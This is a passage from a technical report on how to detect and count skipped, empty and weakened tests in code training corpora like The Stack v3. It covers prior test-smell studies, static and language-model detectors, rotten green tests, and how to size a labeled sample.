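| Redundant Assertion | 0.4% | 42.1% | 4.25% | 4.19% |
| Unknown Test | 8.6% | 88.2% | 23.12% | 24.19% |

The latest versions of the Python projects contained more than three times as many ignored tests as empty ones, but fewer projects had ever contained an ignored test than an empty one. A few projects probably account for many of the ignored tests. Tests without assertions were far more common than the other three smells, but that category includes legitimate smoke tests. None of the Python shares can be converted into a share of test cases, because Fushihara and colleagues left that ratio for later work.

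The C# figures for empty tests are the reverse of those for Python, with 16.83% of suites but only 4.84% of test projects affected. That would be about 1,205 suites in 15 test projects. This is possible, since the largest test project had 1,137 suites, but it would mean that a few projects determine the result.

It could also be a mistake, because some other values in the same results are impossible. Paul and colleagues report one smell in 0.002% of suites, which would be about a seventh of one suite, and ignored tests in 9.81% of test projects, which would be 30.4 projects. The first figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, and the second may reflect an error in rounding or in the total. Until someone reruns the tool on the published list of repositories, the C# figures are better treated as a sign that these patterns also occur in C# than as estimates to apply to a corpus.

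### Disabled tests in Java

In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), Kim, Yang and colleagues tracked tests across successive versions of 15 large Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Maven, from January 2015 to January 2020. These versions spanned about 122,000 commits in all. The researchers counted a test as disabled if a developer added `@Ignore`, set `enabled=false` in its annotation, commented it out or deleted its `@Test` annotation.

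A test skipped by deleting its `@Test` annotation can't be detected in a corpus without version history. The method then looks like any helper method, and Kim and colleagues could identify it as a test only because an earlier or later version had the annotation. Version 3 of The Stack has only one snapshot of each repository.

They found 3,111 changes that disabled a test, affecting 3,017 tests, since developers disabled some of them more than once. By the end of the five years:

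| Outcome | Tests | Share | Median time disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still disabled | 1,251 | 41% | 793 days |
| Enabled again | 918 | 30% | 39 days |
| Deleted | 848 | 28% | 92 days |

Developers may have later re-enabled some of the tests that were still disabled in January 2020. But half of those tests had already been disabled for more than two years, so a fix was probably not coming soon for most of them.

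How long tests stay disabled, shown in the last column, affects any count from a snapshot. A snapshot taken on a random date will usually miss a skip that lasts 39 days but include one that lasts years, so forgotten tests will make up a larger share of the skipped tests in The Stack than of all the tests that developers disable.

The 41% is a share of tests that developers had already disabled, and 3,111 is a number of changes, so neither is the share of all tests that were disabled. Kim and colleagues do not report how many tests the systems had in total, but they do report about 3.3 million lines of test code in 2020, or about one test that stayed disabled for every 2,600 lines. If the average test case took up 20 lines, including its share of imports and helpers, about 0.8% of test cases would be disabled. The 20 lines are a guess. The true share could be quite a bit higher, because the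 calculation leaves out tests that were already disabled before 2015 and counts a disabled class as one test.

To learn why developers disabled tests, two of the researchers read the code, commit messages and bug reports for a sample. Their categories contain 327 cases:

| Reason | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To hide a test failure | 133 | 40.6% |
| As a precaution while changing a feature | 78 | 23.8% |
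| To run the test by hand instead | 38 | 11.6% |
| Trouble with outside software | 21 | 6.4% |
| Design of the tests | 16 | 4.9% |
| Other or unknown | 41 | 12.5% |

Of the 133 cases in the first row, 81 were tests that developers turned off while working on a bug, and 42 were flaky tests, only seven of which were later turned back on. The third row includes tests that need a secret key or a database that someone has to set up, and tests that are too slow to run every time. Skipping these tests is reasonable, but the skips still count under the codebook because the tests no longer run automatically.

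Hiding failures was a much more common reason in Kim and colleagues' study than flakiness was in Job and Hora's, which covered only tests tied to an operating system. Kim and colleagues needed commit messages and bug reports as well as the code to establish the reasons, and they still found no explanation in 32 cases. This matters more for a corpus study, because version 3 of The Stack has neither, and the share of unexplained skips would presumably be much larger.

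### Skips in the text and skips in a test run

The studies above look for patterns in source code. Another approach is to run the tests and count how many are skipped. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) is a collection of 50 Python projects with working test suites, built mainly to help researchers study how programs behave as they run. Of its 29,511 tests, 27,569 passed, 270 failed and 1,672 (5.7%) were skipped.

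This rate does not measure the same thing as a count of skip markers. Consider a test that reads a tax rate from a file that exists only on Linux and similar systems:

```python
@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32", reason="reads /etc/tax.conf")
@pytest.mark.parametrize("year", [2023, 2024, 2025])
def test_rate_from_file(year):
    assert rate_from_file(year) == 0.20
```

The file has one test case with one skip marker, but the second decorator makes pytest run the function once for each year and report three tests. All three run on Linux, so the report has no skips there, while on Windows it has three.

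Pytest can also skip tests that have no skip marker. If a test file begins with `pytest.importorskip("numpy")`, pytest skips the whole file on any machine without the numpy library, even if no test in it has a marker. Commented-out tests do not appear in a run, either as skips or in the total. The share of test cases with a skip marker could therefore be higher or lower than 5.7%.

Bouzenia and colleagues do not break down the skips by reason. They attribute the failures mainly to missing hardware, such as a graphics processor, and to tests that need a different operating system or an online service with a login. The same conditions probably account for many of the skips, because careful developers write skips for those cases. If so, a large part of the 5.7% does not reflect weakened tests. The researchers also replaced 51 test files in 18 projects, for example because a test never finished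 or used too much memory, and the result depends on these repairs.

Running tests is also impractical for most of a corpus. *DeepDebug* (2021), a system that fixes Python bugs, was pretrained on 200,000 repositories. About 35,000 of them had tests and a file listing the software they needed. Running pytest on each of these produced passing tests from 10,000, or 5% of the total.

### How many projects have tests

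Those 35,000 repositories are 17.5% of the total. This figure is a useful hint because the repositories come from an actual pretraining corpus. The share with tests must be somewhat higher, since a repository could have tests but no list of required software.

Gonzalez, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns*, arrived at almost the same figure by another route. They examined 82,447 GitHub projects in 48 languages and counted a file as a test if it imported one of 251 known testing frameworks and contained typical test keywords. By that rule 17.17% of projects had tests. Their breakdown by size adds up to slightly more, 15,119 projects or 18.3%, and they do not explain the difference. Size matters far more than this discrepancy:

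| Lines of code | Projects | Share with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 38,379 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25,425 | 16.5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13,322 | 31.0% |
| 100,000 or more | 5,321 | 67.2% |

On average, the projects had 6 lines of test code for every 100 lines of other code.

Those figures are nearly a decade old, and testing may have become more common since. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) found a directory named `tests` in 35.5% of 10,000 repositories and one named `test` in 30.0%. Some repositories have both, so the share with at least one lies between 35.5% and 65.5%. Other projects keep their tests in directories with different names or next to the code. But the study included only repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 100 commits, and larger, more popular projects are more likely to have tests.

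If the 17% rate also held for The Stack v3, very roughly 29 million of the 173 million repositories in its training set would have tests. This suggests that most repositories have no tests to weaken.

### One repository and seven denominators

A count of skipped tests can be divided by the number of test cases, test suites, test files, files of any kind, repositories or tokens. Tokens can also be weighted by how often they appear in training. Suppose the repository described earlier, which has 200 test cases in 20 test files and four skipped tests in one of those files, also has 40 test suites and 300 files in all. The four skipped tests are in the same suite, and each is 100 tokens long. The repository has 500,000 tokens, 400,000 of them in Python files.

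| Unit | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Test suites | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Test files | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| All files | 1 | 300 | 0.33% |
| Repositories | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Tokens | 400 | 500,000 | 0.08% |
| Tokens in training, if the model reads Python files twice and others once | 800 | 900,000 | 0.089% |

The share of tokens follows from the share of test cases:

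$$p_{\text{token}} = p_{\text{case}} \times \frac{n\,\ell}{T}$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases, $\ell$ is the average length of an affected test case in tokens, and $T$ is the total number of tokens. Here it gives 0.02 × 200 × 100 / 500,000, or 0.08%.

There is no such formula for files, because the share of files with skipped tests depends on how those tests are spread across files. If the same four tests were in four different files instead of one, that share would rise from 5% to 20%, while the shares of test cases and tokens would stay the same.

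Most repositories have no tests, so suppose the corpus consists of this one and five tiny ones, each with 6 files, 4,000 tokens and no tests. The shares of test cases and test files stay at 2% and 5%, but the share of repositories falls from 100% to 17%. The shares of all files and of tokens fall only slightly, to 0.30% and 0.077%, because the tiny repositories contain so little. A rate per repository therefore depends mostly on small projects, and a rate per token mostly on large ones.

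A published rate depends on which total is used. The 44 Python projects with an empty test are 17.7% of the 248 in which Wang and colleagues found `unittest` tests, but 9.8% of the 450 on which they ran the tool. "All files" is also ambiguous. Hugging Face lists 43.9 billion files in the full version 3, but 28.3 billion of these are entries without text, such as images, very large files and formats that the language detector did not recognize. Excluding them would make a rate per file almost three times as high.

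Developers also seldom train on a corpus exactly as it stands. In the training data for *StarCoder* (2023), CSS files, which style web pages, took up 11.93 GB after filtering but were weighted as only 3 GB. Giving less weight to files that contain no tests slightly raises the share of everything else, including weakened tests. Training on the whole set several times, as Lozhkov and colleagues did for StarCoder2, leaves that share unchanged.

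The test case is the best main unit for counting skipped tests and weakened assertions, because it is what a developer skips or weakens. It is also the unit least affected by the amount of unrelated material in the corpus. The weighted token share instead measures how much of a model's training consists of such code. Stubbed implementations need a different denominator, since a stub is not a test. The natural one is the number of functions that at least one test calls, and counting them requires matching tests to the code they exercise.

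### Popular projects and ordinary ones

Almost all the smell and skip rates above come from popular projects with long histories. Wang and colleagues began with 26,072 Python projects that had at least 50 stars and were not copies of other projects. They drew 10,000 at random, of which 4,580 had at least one change to a test file. They then required at least 1,000 commits, ten contributors, two years of history and recent activity, which left 450. Kim and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the 1,000 most-starred Java systems, keeping only active ones in the top 10% for size, stars and commits. The 50 projects in DyPyBench came from a curated list and had at least 500 stars.

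These are sensible ways to find projects with serious testing, but such projects are a tiny part of GitHub. Hora and colleagues found 116,013 repositories that met their conditions, about one for every 1,900 repositories in the full Stack v3. The median repository in their sample had 211 files and 557 commits. The ten repositories in Hugging Face's preview of the version 3 training set have a median of 3 files and 5 commits, and include a calculator, a practice navigation bar and a simple three-file website. None of the ten comes close to 1,000 commits, though they are not a random sample.

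Wang and colleagues checked for bias by running PyNose on a second set of 239 projects with 500 to 1,000 commits. They found similar rates and concluded that their results were unbiased. But the second set had to meet all the other conditions, including the stars and the ten contributors. The agreement therefore shows that halving the required number of commits makes little difference among popular projects. It isn't evidence about other kinds of code, such as students' homework.

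Even the direction of the bias is hard to tell. Popular projects have more people reviewing changes, who may object to a test that checks nothing, but long histories give tests more time to break. The number of ignored tests tended to rise over time in 19.7% of the projects that Fushihara and colleagues studied and to fall in 6.5%, while most of the others never had any. Part of that rise may reflect growing test suites. Beginners' projects may have fewer forgotten skips and more placeholder tests. PyNose's rarest smell, a test suite that still has the PyCharm editor's default name, appeared in only two of the 248 projects, but it is probably more common among people writing their first test.

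The bias is probably smaller per test case than per repository, because large projects are more likely to have tests and likely to have more of them. Version 3 records the stars and commits of every repository, so researchers can check this. A count over the corpus could give separate rates for popular and obscure projects, and show how far the rates in existing studies are from those in the code that models train on.

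## Finding the patterns by reading code without running it

A static detector labels code from its text alone, so it also works on repositories that will not run. It has to recognize test code first, because identifying the patterns and counting the total both depend on knowing which code is test code.

### Recognizing test code

The rule that takes the least compute identifies test files by their paths. By default, pytest collects files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, and Jest tests usually have names ending in `.test.js` or `.spec.js`. Version 3 of The Stack lists every file's path, so this rule doesn't need the files' text. However, it misses tests in unexpected places. For example, *Automating Test Case Identification in Java Open Source Projects on GitHub* (Madeja, Porubän and colleagues, 2021) points out that a search limited to `src/test` misses Android projects, which use `src/androidTest`.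 Searching for "test" anywhere in a name can match files that aren't tests, because 532 English words contain it, including "fastest".

An import is better evidence and also identifies the framework, but pytest files do not have to import pytest. In the tax example, `test_prices.py` originally imported only `prices`. Jest supplies `test` and `expect` automatically, so many Jest files import no framework either. Gonzalez and colleagues found tests in 17% of projects, but they required an import, so their figure may be somewhat low.

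The third kind of evidence is the framework's own markers, such as `@Test` in Java or a function name that begins with `test`. Madeja and colleagues combined markers with imports in a program that counts Java test cases without parsing the code:

1. Remove the comments and the bodies of the methods.
2. Count the `@Test` annotations, the public methods, and the public methods whose names begin with `test`.
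3. If the file imports JUnit 4, use the number of annotations. If it imports JUnit 3, use the number of names.
4. If it imports TestNG, another Java framework, use the annotations, unless `@Test` stands above the whole class. In that case every public method is a test case.
5. If it imports none of these, use the names, or the annotations if no name matches.

They compared the result with hand labels for 28,975 methods. The program found 99.68% of the test cases and left 91.25% of the other methods unflagged. Most of the errors came from tests that run from a `main()` function without a framework. These tests appeared in 15% of the classes they analyzed. Accuracy may differ in ordinary code because they deliberately chose files in which the word "test" was very common. Step 2 can also miss tests in newer Java code because a search for `@Test` does not match JUnit 5's `@ParameterizedTest`.

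The number of times "test" appears in a file had a correlation of only 0.655 with the number of test cases in it, so counting the word can't replace these methods.

### Three snippets

Three short pieces of Python are enough to separate the main types of detector. The first is a skipped test whose marker has another name:

```python
from pytest import mark as m

@m.skip
def test_total():
    assert total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20) == 18.00
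```

The next is sample text inside a string, of the sort found in the tests of a test runner:

```python
SAMPLE = """
@pytest.mark.skip
def test_sample():
    pass
"""
```

The last is a commented-out test:

```python
# def test_discount():
#     assert total_with_tax([10.00, -2.00], 0.20) == 9.60
```

Under the codebook, the renamed marker and the commented-out test count and the string does not.

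### Text search

The obvious text search is the regular expression `pytest\.mark\.skip\b`, where `\b` marks the end of a word, which excludes `skipif`. It gets all three snippets wrong, because it misses the renamed marker, flags the string, and finds nothing in the comment. Loosening the expression to `\.skip\b` catches the renamed marker but also matches unrelated calls such as `reader.skip(4)` and still flags the string.

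Text search is fast, works in any language, and is the natural way to search comments, which a parser ignores. rslint's *no-commented-out-tests*, a reimplementation of the Jest rule, searches each comment line by line for `test`, `it` or `describe`, with an optional `x` or `f` prefix and an optional ending such as `.skip`.

That is good enough for a warning to a developer but not for a count. A commented-out `describe` block with three tests in it has four matching lines, and a comment that explains how to call `describe(` matches too. The codebook asks for a whole test case with a name and a body. For Python, a stricter procedure is:

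1. Extract the comments with a tokenizer (the part of a parser that splits code into words and symbols). Searching for `#` would also find the ones inside strings.
2. Join comment lines that directly follow one another into a block.
3. Remove the `#` and the shared indentation from each line.
4. Look for lines that begin with `def test` or `async def test`.
5. Take each such line with the indented lines below it, and try to parse the result as Python.
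6. If it parses, count one test case. If it does not, record "cannot tell".
7. Leave out blocks that the surrounding comment introduces as a usage example.
8. If the file has a live test of the same name, record the case separately, because the comment is probably an older version of that test.

The commented-out discount test passes through these steps as one complete function. For Java, step 4 looks for `@Test` followed by a method, and for JavaScript it can use rslint's pattern. Matching braces then mark the end of the test.

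Python programmers also disable code by putting triple quotes around it. The result is a string, like `SAMPLE`, but it stands alone as a statement instead of being assigned to a variable. This difference is visible in a syntax tree but hard to detect with text search.

### Syntax trees

A parser turns a file into a tree in which every function, call, string and comment is a separate node. Tree-sitter is a widely used parser that covers many languages and produces a tree even when the code contains errors. ast-grep is a search tool built on it. This ast-grep rule finds the pytest marker:

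```yaml
id: unconditional-skip
language: python
rule:
  kind: decorator
  has:
    pattern: pytest.mark.skip
    stopBy: end
```

The rule matches any decorator (a line that starts with `@` above a function or class) that contains the expression `pytest.mark.skip`, with or without a reason in brackets. The string no longer causes a false alarm, because its contents are not a decorator. The rule still misses the renamed marker and the commented-out test. ast-grep's *tool comparison* says the tool may miss matches because it works only on syntax. *Bugs and limitations*, in the documentation for pyastgrep, a similar tool for Python, describes this difficulty: programmers can import a function in several ways, and a different module may have a function of the same name.

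One match can also cover many test cases, so the number of matches has to be converted into a number of tests. A skip marker above a class skips every test in it, and the line `pytestmark = pytest.mark.skip` skips every test in a file without any decorator.

Syntax trees suit patterns that are visible in the shape of the code, such as `assert True`, or an assertion inside a `try` whose handler contains only `pass`. They can also find candidate stubs. This tree-sitter query matches Python functions that do nothing except return a constant:

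```
(function_definition
  body: (block
    . (return_statement
        [(integer) (float) (string) (true) (false) (none)]) .))
```

The two dots require the `return` to be both the first and the last statement in the body. The query finds the stub that returns 18.00 but misses the same stub with a docstring (a description at the top of the function). It also misses `return -1`, because the grammar treats `-1` as an operation on 1.

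False positives are the larger problem, because functions are often correct to return a constant. Besides test doubles and methods like `supports_refunds`, the query matches functions that return a plug-in's name, a version number or a default for subclasses to override.

A function that returns a constant is more suspicious if it takes inputs such as `prices` and `rate` and uses neither than if it takes no inputs, although methods that have to fit a shared interface often ignore their inputs too. The detector can also look for a test that calls the function and expects the same constant. But a proper test of `supports_refunds` does the same, so a match doesn't show whether the function is a stub or correctly returns a fact about the shop. Someone has to judge from the function's name what it is supposed to do.

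### Searching 52 million files

Parsing is slower than looking up saved results, so it makes sense to parse a corpus once and keep the output. Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWHForest* for 52.1 million files from Stack-Edu, an educational subset of The Stack v2. Their index covers 40% of the eligible files in the ten largest languages and lists 341 million functions, methods and classes. It took 7.1 hours to build on a 128-core machine and takes up 37.7 GB.

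The program parses each file with tree-sitter, throws the text away and keeps three sorts of facts about the tree:

- which construct directly contains which, such as an `if` and its condition
- which word or value appears in which role, such as `eval` as the function in a call
- which construct appears anywhere inside which, such as `await` inside a `for` loop

For each fact, the index stores a list of the files where it holds. A search breaks a pattern into these facts and keeps only the files that appear on every fact's list. It then downloads those files and checks them with ast-grep. Of 61 trial searches, 16 returned exact results from the index without downloading any files. For the other 45, the median share of files left to check was 0.53%. Pennino and colleagues tested 1.2 million random pairs of patterns and files and found no missed matches.

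By exact count, 207,111 of the 9.48 million Python files in the index (about 2.2%) have an `except` handler that contains `pass`, a pattern close to a swallowed failure. Most of these files are probably not tests, so the count is weak evidence about tests for now. The next steps would be to keep only files with test-like paths and to require an `assert` inside the `try`.

The index also gives every function a fingerprint based only on its syntax, ignoring names and values. Two-parameter Python functions that just return a decimal number therefore have the same fingerprint as the `return 18.00` stub, unless they have type annotations or comments, and anyone can count them without downloading a file. Anyone can also count parameterless functions whose body is `assert True` this way. But common fingerprints usually belong to routine code. Among Java definitions of at least 20 nodes, 33.8% have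 a fingerprint that occurs more than 100 times, mostly because of constructors and accessors (methods that only read or set a value).

SWHForest has limits for this purpose, one of which is that it analyzes each file separately. It also stores words and values as hashes (fixed-length codes), so it cannot search inside a comment for `def test`. Parsing is less reliable in some languages. Tree-sitter could not fully parse 12.1% of the C files, mainly because of macros. When the researchers compared tree-sitter with Python's own parser on 50,000 files, one or the other rejected 11% of them. A detector that drops unparsable files may therefore omit a sizable and probably unrepresentative part of the corpus.

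The build processed about 2,000 files per second. At that speed, one such machine would take 90 days to process the roughly 15.6 billion files with text in the full version 3.

### Resolving names across files

Finding the renamed marker requires a detector that tracks imports. It reads `from pytest import mark as m`, records that `m` means `pytest.mark`, and expands `@m.skip` to `@pytest.mark.skip` before applying the rule. Semgrep, a code scanner with user-written rules, can follow an import to where the code uses it. It also offers analysis across files, which the `@minversion` example requires because one module defines the skip and another applies it. Semgrep's *data flow overview* explains that, to stay fast, the tool treats every path through the code as possible, even paths that can never run, and may lose track of a value that passes through an array.

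| Detector | Renamed marker (should count) | Marker in a string (should not) | Commented-out test (should count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for `pytest.mark.skip` | missed | false alarm | missed |
| ast-grep rule | missed | correct | missed |
| Rule that resolves imports | found | correct | missed |
| Comment procedure | missed | correct | found |

The last two rows together handle all three snippets.

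Assertions in helper functions need the same treatment. A test may consist of the single line `check_total([10.00, 5.00], 0.20, 18.00)`, with the assertion in another file. RTj, a Java tool for finding assertions that never run, defines a helper as a method that contains an assertion or calls another helper. A detector can apply this definition repeatedly until it finds no new helpers, and only then label the remaining tests as having no assertion. If the helper's file is missing from the corpus, the detector should label the test "cannot tell".

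Settings that exclude tests are harder to detect because the evidence is spread across several files. The detector has to read `pytest.ini`, `pom.xml` and the scripts that start the tests, extract patterns such as `--ignore=tests/slow`, and match them against the test files in the same repository. It then has to check that no other script runs those tests separately. It can't detect options that a developer types by hand, because the repository doesn't record them.

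### Language models as detectors

Detection rules exist for only some languages. *Test Smell Detection Tools* (Aljedaani et al., 2021) catalogs the 22 tools that researchers had published by the end of 2020, which supported only Java, Scala, Smalltalk and C++. PyNose and xNose have since added support for Python and C#. For most other languages in The Stack, someone would have to write the rules. Skipped tests are easy to match (`#[ignore]` in Rust, `t.Skip()` in Go), but finding tests without assertions requires a list of every common assertion library.

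A language model can search for a pattern using only a description of it. Given the whole file, it could in principle get all three snippets right, because the file contains the import, the quotation marks and the comment. The results depend heavily on the prompt, however. Melo, Simões and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic SLMs*, told their models to ignore code comments, which would rule out the commented-out test.

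The measured accuracy is mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Detecting Test Smells*, a 2024 study with that title, put the best model, ChatGPT-4, at 70%. Santana, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells*, took tests that PyNose or its Java counterpart tsDetect had flagged, added an equal number of unflagged ones, and asked three models whether each test had a given smell. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall, with 74.35% in Python and 80.32% in Java. The results for the four smells closest to test weakening were much more uneven:

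| Smell | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Python / Java) | GPT-4 Turbo (Python / Java) | Llama 3 70B (Python / Java) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | 100% / 60.7% | 100% / 56.2% | 100% / 53.9% |
| Empty Test | 100% / 84.6% | 50.0% / 69.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Redundant Assertion | 25.0% / 59.2% | 25.0% / 59.2% | 66.7% / 36.8% |
| Unknown Test (no assertion) | 32.8% / 58.1% | 28.7% / 51.6% | 22.3% / 24.7% |

Santana and colleagues call these figures both accuracy and detection percentages. They are more likely the share of flagged tests that the model also flagged, because many would be below chance if they were accuracy on an evenly split sample. If so, they are sensitivities and don't measure false alarms.

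The models' scores also measure agreement with a tool, not with people. Models that found every skip marker in Python missed about four in ten in Java, where the marker is just as plain. This is odd, and the cause may be the labels or how much of the file the model received. Rule-based tools can be badly wrong. The makers of tsDetect reported an average F-score of 96.5% (a measure that combines false alarms and misses). But in *Test smells 20 years later*, Panichella, Panichella and colleagues (2022) labeled hundreds of test suites by hand for six smells and found that an older tool had misclassified over 70% of the smells in automatically generated tests. They warn against relying on tool authors' checks of their own rules.

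Melo and colleagues tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, using individual examples from real Java projects. In a four-agent setup, where one agent looked for the smell and another checked its answer, the models found between 78% and 100% of the smells. However, all 150 examples contained the smell in question, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The only model with a perfect score was the smallest, and its explanations were less accurate than those of two larger models. None of the five smells was a skipped test or a stub.

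Work from 2026 has turned to related problems. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, on detecting design flaws in ordinary code. They did best on flaws with a clear syntactic form, and all of them had F-scores below 0.40 on the hardest flaw, a subclass that rejects what it inherits. *An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells* (2026) examines English instructions for human testers of the Ubuntu operating system. Today's best models would probably do much better on code than those in the 2025 studies, but measuring the improvement would require hand-labeled skips, stubs and weak assertions, together with clean tests that resemble them.

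Even a perfect model would take a lot of compute to run on everything, since the training set of version 3 has about 4.9 trillion tokens. It makes more sense to select candidates with fast rules and have a model judge only those. The model can remove false alarms but cannot recover anything the rules missed, so the rules should select too many candidates rather than too few.

Checking for misses is difficult when a pattern is rare. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), which describes a detector for flaws in programs that call language models, reports that two of its patterns were too rare in random files to estimate how many instances the detector missed. It relies instead on alerts checked by hand and on small, purpose-written examples that the detector must flag or must leave alone. The three snippets above could be the first examples in a similar test set.

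### Assertions that never run

Some tests contain a sensible assertion that never executes. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) named these "rotten green tests" in *Rotten Green Tests*, because test runners show a pass in green. They found 294 such tests among 19,905 (about 1.5%) in Pharo, a language descended from Smalltalk.

Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, built the equivalent tool for Java. RTj first reads each test and lists its assertions and calls to helpers. It then runs the tests while recording which lines execute, and labels a test as rotten if it passed but a listed assertion did not run. In 67 popular Java projects, it reported 427 rotten tests, spread over 26 of them:

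| Kind | Tests | Projects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 253 | 18 | The assertion is in a branch of an `if` that does not run |
| Fully rotten | 110 | 16 | The assertion does not run for another reason, such as a loop over an empty list |
| Skip | 48 | 6 | The test returns before it reaches its assertions |
| Missed fail | 16 | 6 | The developer wrote `assertTrue(false)` where `fail()` was meant |

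Martinez and colleagues do not report how many tests they ran, so there is no rate per test case. One project, OptaPlanner, accounts for 104 of the 253 context-dependent tests.

A loop shows why reading is not enough:

```python
def test_saved_baskets():
    for basket in load_baskets():
        assert total_with_tax(basket, 0.20) > sum(basket)
```

If a test makes its assertions inside a loop over `load_baskets()`, it passes without checking anything when that function returns an empty list. The list may depend on a database or on a file that no longer exists, so the code alone may not show whether it is empty. A static detector can flag every assertion inside a loop or a branch, but most of those assertions do run, so the number of flags would be nearly useless as a count of tests that check nothing.

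The missed fails are an exception because RTj finds them by reading the code alone and does not check whether they ran. They also do not weaken a test under the set definition, since an assertion that always fails cannot let a wrong program pass. Excluding them brings the total to 411.

Running the tests does not settle every case either. One test in the Java library StreamEx has a branch with assertions for Java 9 and another with assertions for other versions, so every run skips some assertions. RTj labels such tests separately.

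Its analysis took between 1 and 20 minutes per project, on projects that could be built. For C++, the check can instead go in the test framework. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes a modified version of Google's framework that found 183 rotten assertions in LLVM, a large compiler project. Neither method works on the many repositories in a corpus that will not run. A static count therefore misses most rotten tests, and could only be supplemented with a rate from the minority of projects that do run.

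An assertion can also run every time and still be unable to fail:

```python
def test_receipt():
    expected = total_with_tax([10.00, 5.00], 0.20)
    assert make_receipt([10.00, 5.00], 0.20).total == expected
```

Suppose a test compares the total from `make_receipt` with the result of `total_with_tax`. If `make_receipt` itself calls `total_with_tax`, a bug that omits the tax changes both values equally, and the test still passes. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, looked for a rule against this in five sets of tools, including RTj, tsDetect and SonarQube, and found none. In tests of an air traffic control simulator, he replaced one such expected value with one taken from published flight procedures, and the test caught 8 more of 46 artificial bugs. He tested only one system, which he wrote himself, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

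Unlike rotten tests, tests that take their expected values from the code under test are partly detectable by static analysis. According to Canedo, imports and calls are enough to establish that a test does this, but he had to read each test to work out whether it hid any bugs.

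## Drawing a sample from billions of files

Simple detection rules can run on an entire corpus, but the slower steps can't. Someone has to judge whether a loose assertion was a reasonable check, a language model takes far more compute per file than a parser, and tracing an imported skip marker requires several files from the same repository. Builders of training data have the same problem. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 Python samples out of more than 35 million, mostly to spare people tedious work, and a small classifier trained on those ratings judged the rest. Running the tests is harder still. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied changes to 391 Java repositories and could build only 95 of them.

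A study therefore has to label a sample. The size of the corpus hardly affects how large the sample should be, because the margin of error depends on how many test cases are labeled, not on what fraction of the corpus they make up. A random sample of 3,000 is almost as precise for a billion test cases as for a million.

### Test cases from the same repository

Test cases in one repository often have the same authors, settings and helper functions. A developer who disables a class switches off every test in it, and someone who writes one test without an assertion will probably write more. A second test case from the same project therefore adds less information than one from a different project. The 427 rotten tests that Martinez and colleagues found in Java were all in 26 of the 67 projects they studied, though some of that unevenness may reflect the size of the projects.

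The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much test cases in the same repository resemble each other. If each test case scores 1 when it is weakened and 0 when it is not, $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two test cases from the same repository. It is 0 if they are no more alike than test cases from different repositories, and 1 if, in every repository, either all test cases are weakened or none are.

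There seems to be no published value of $\rho$ for weakened tests. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found 0.39 for the time repositories take to accept or close changes proposed by coding agents, which is a quite different measure. For household surveys whose clusters are districts or villages, Kalton, Brick and Lê give values near zero for many variables, such as age and sex, and 0.03 to 0.05 for some others (*Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*). They say the value can be high for something like access to a clinic, which either everyone in a village has or no one does. A setting that excludes a whole test directory is similar, because it affects every test in the directory.

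The Python data on empty tests allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. Wang and colleagues found empty tests in 0.7% of test suites and 17.7% of projects. If every project had the average 67 suites, and the rate varied between projects according to a beta distribution (a standard model for varying proportions), a $\rho$ of about 0.05 would reproduce both figures. Differences in project size explain part of the pattern, so the true value for empty tests may be lower. The value for skipped tests could well be higher, since developers often skip tests in groups.

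### How many test cases to label

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, compared with an independent sample of the same size. If a study labels $m$ test cases in each repository, it is

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975) gives a short derivation. The variance of a sum of $m$ scores, each with variance $v$, is $mv$ if the scores are independent. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs adds $\rho v$, so the variance becomes $mv + m(m-1)\rho v$. Dividing this by $mv$ gives the formula, $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

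Suppose the true rate is about 2% and a study should measure it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. With independent test cases it would need

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}012$$

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Now suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2 and the study labels 20 test cases per repository. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so it needs about 14,500 test cases. Other choices of $m$ give very different totals:

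| Test cases per repository | Design effect | Test cases needed | Repositories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3,012 | 3,012 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5,422 | 1,085 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 14,458 | 723 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 62,650 | 627 |

Going from 20 to 100 test cases per repository more than quadruples the labeling and saves only 96 repositories. No amount of labeling would bring the number of repositories below about 602, which is $\rho n_0$. If preparing a repository takes as much work as labeling $c$ test cases, the total work is lowest at $m = \sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$. With $c = 25$ and $\rho = 0.2$, that is 10 test cases per repository.

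These totals depend heavily on $\rho$, so it is worth estimating in a pilot study. Sampling 20 test cases per repository would require about 5,900 labels if $\rho$ were 0.05, compared with 14,500 if it were 0.2. If a pilot with 20 test cases per repository produces three times the variance of an independent sample, then $\rho$ is (3 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 0.11. Each pattern needs its own estimate, because assertion-free tests may cluster more or less than skipped ones.

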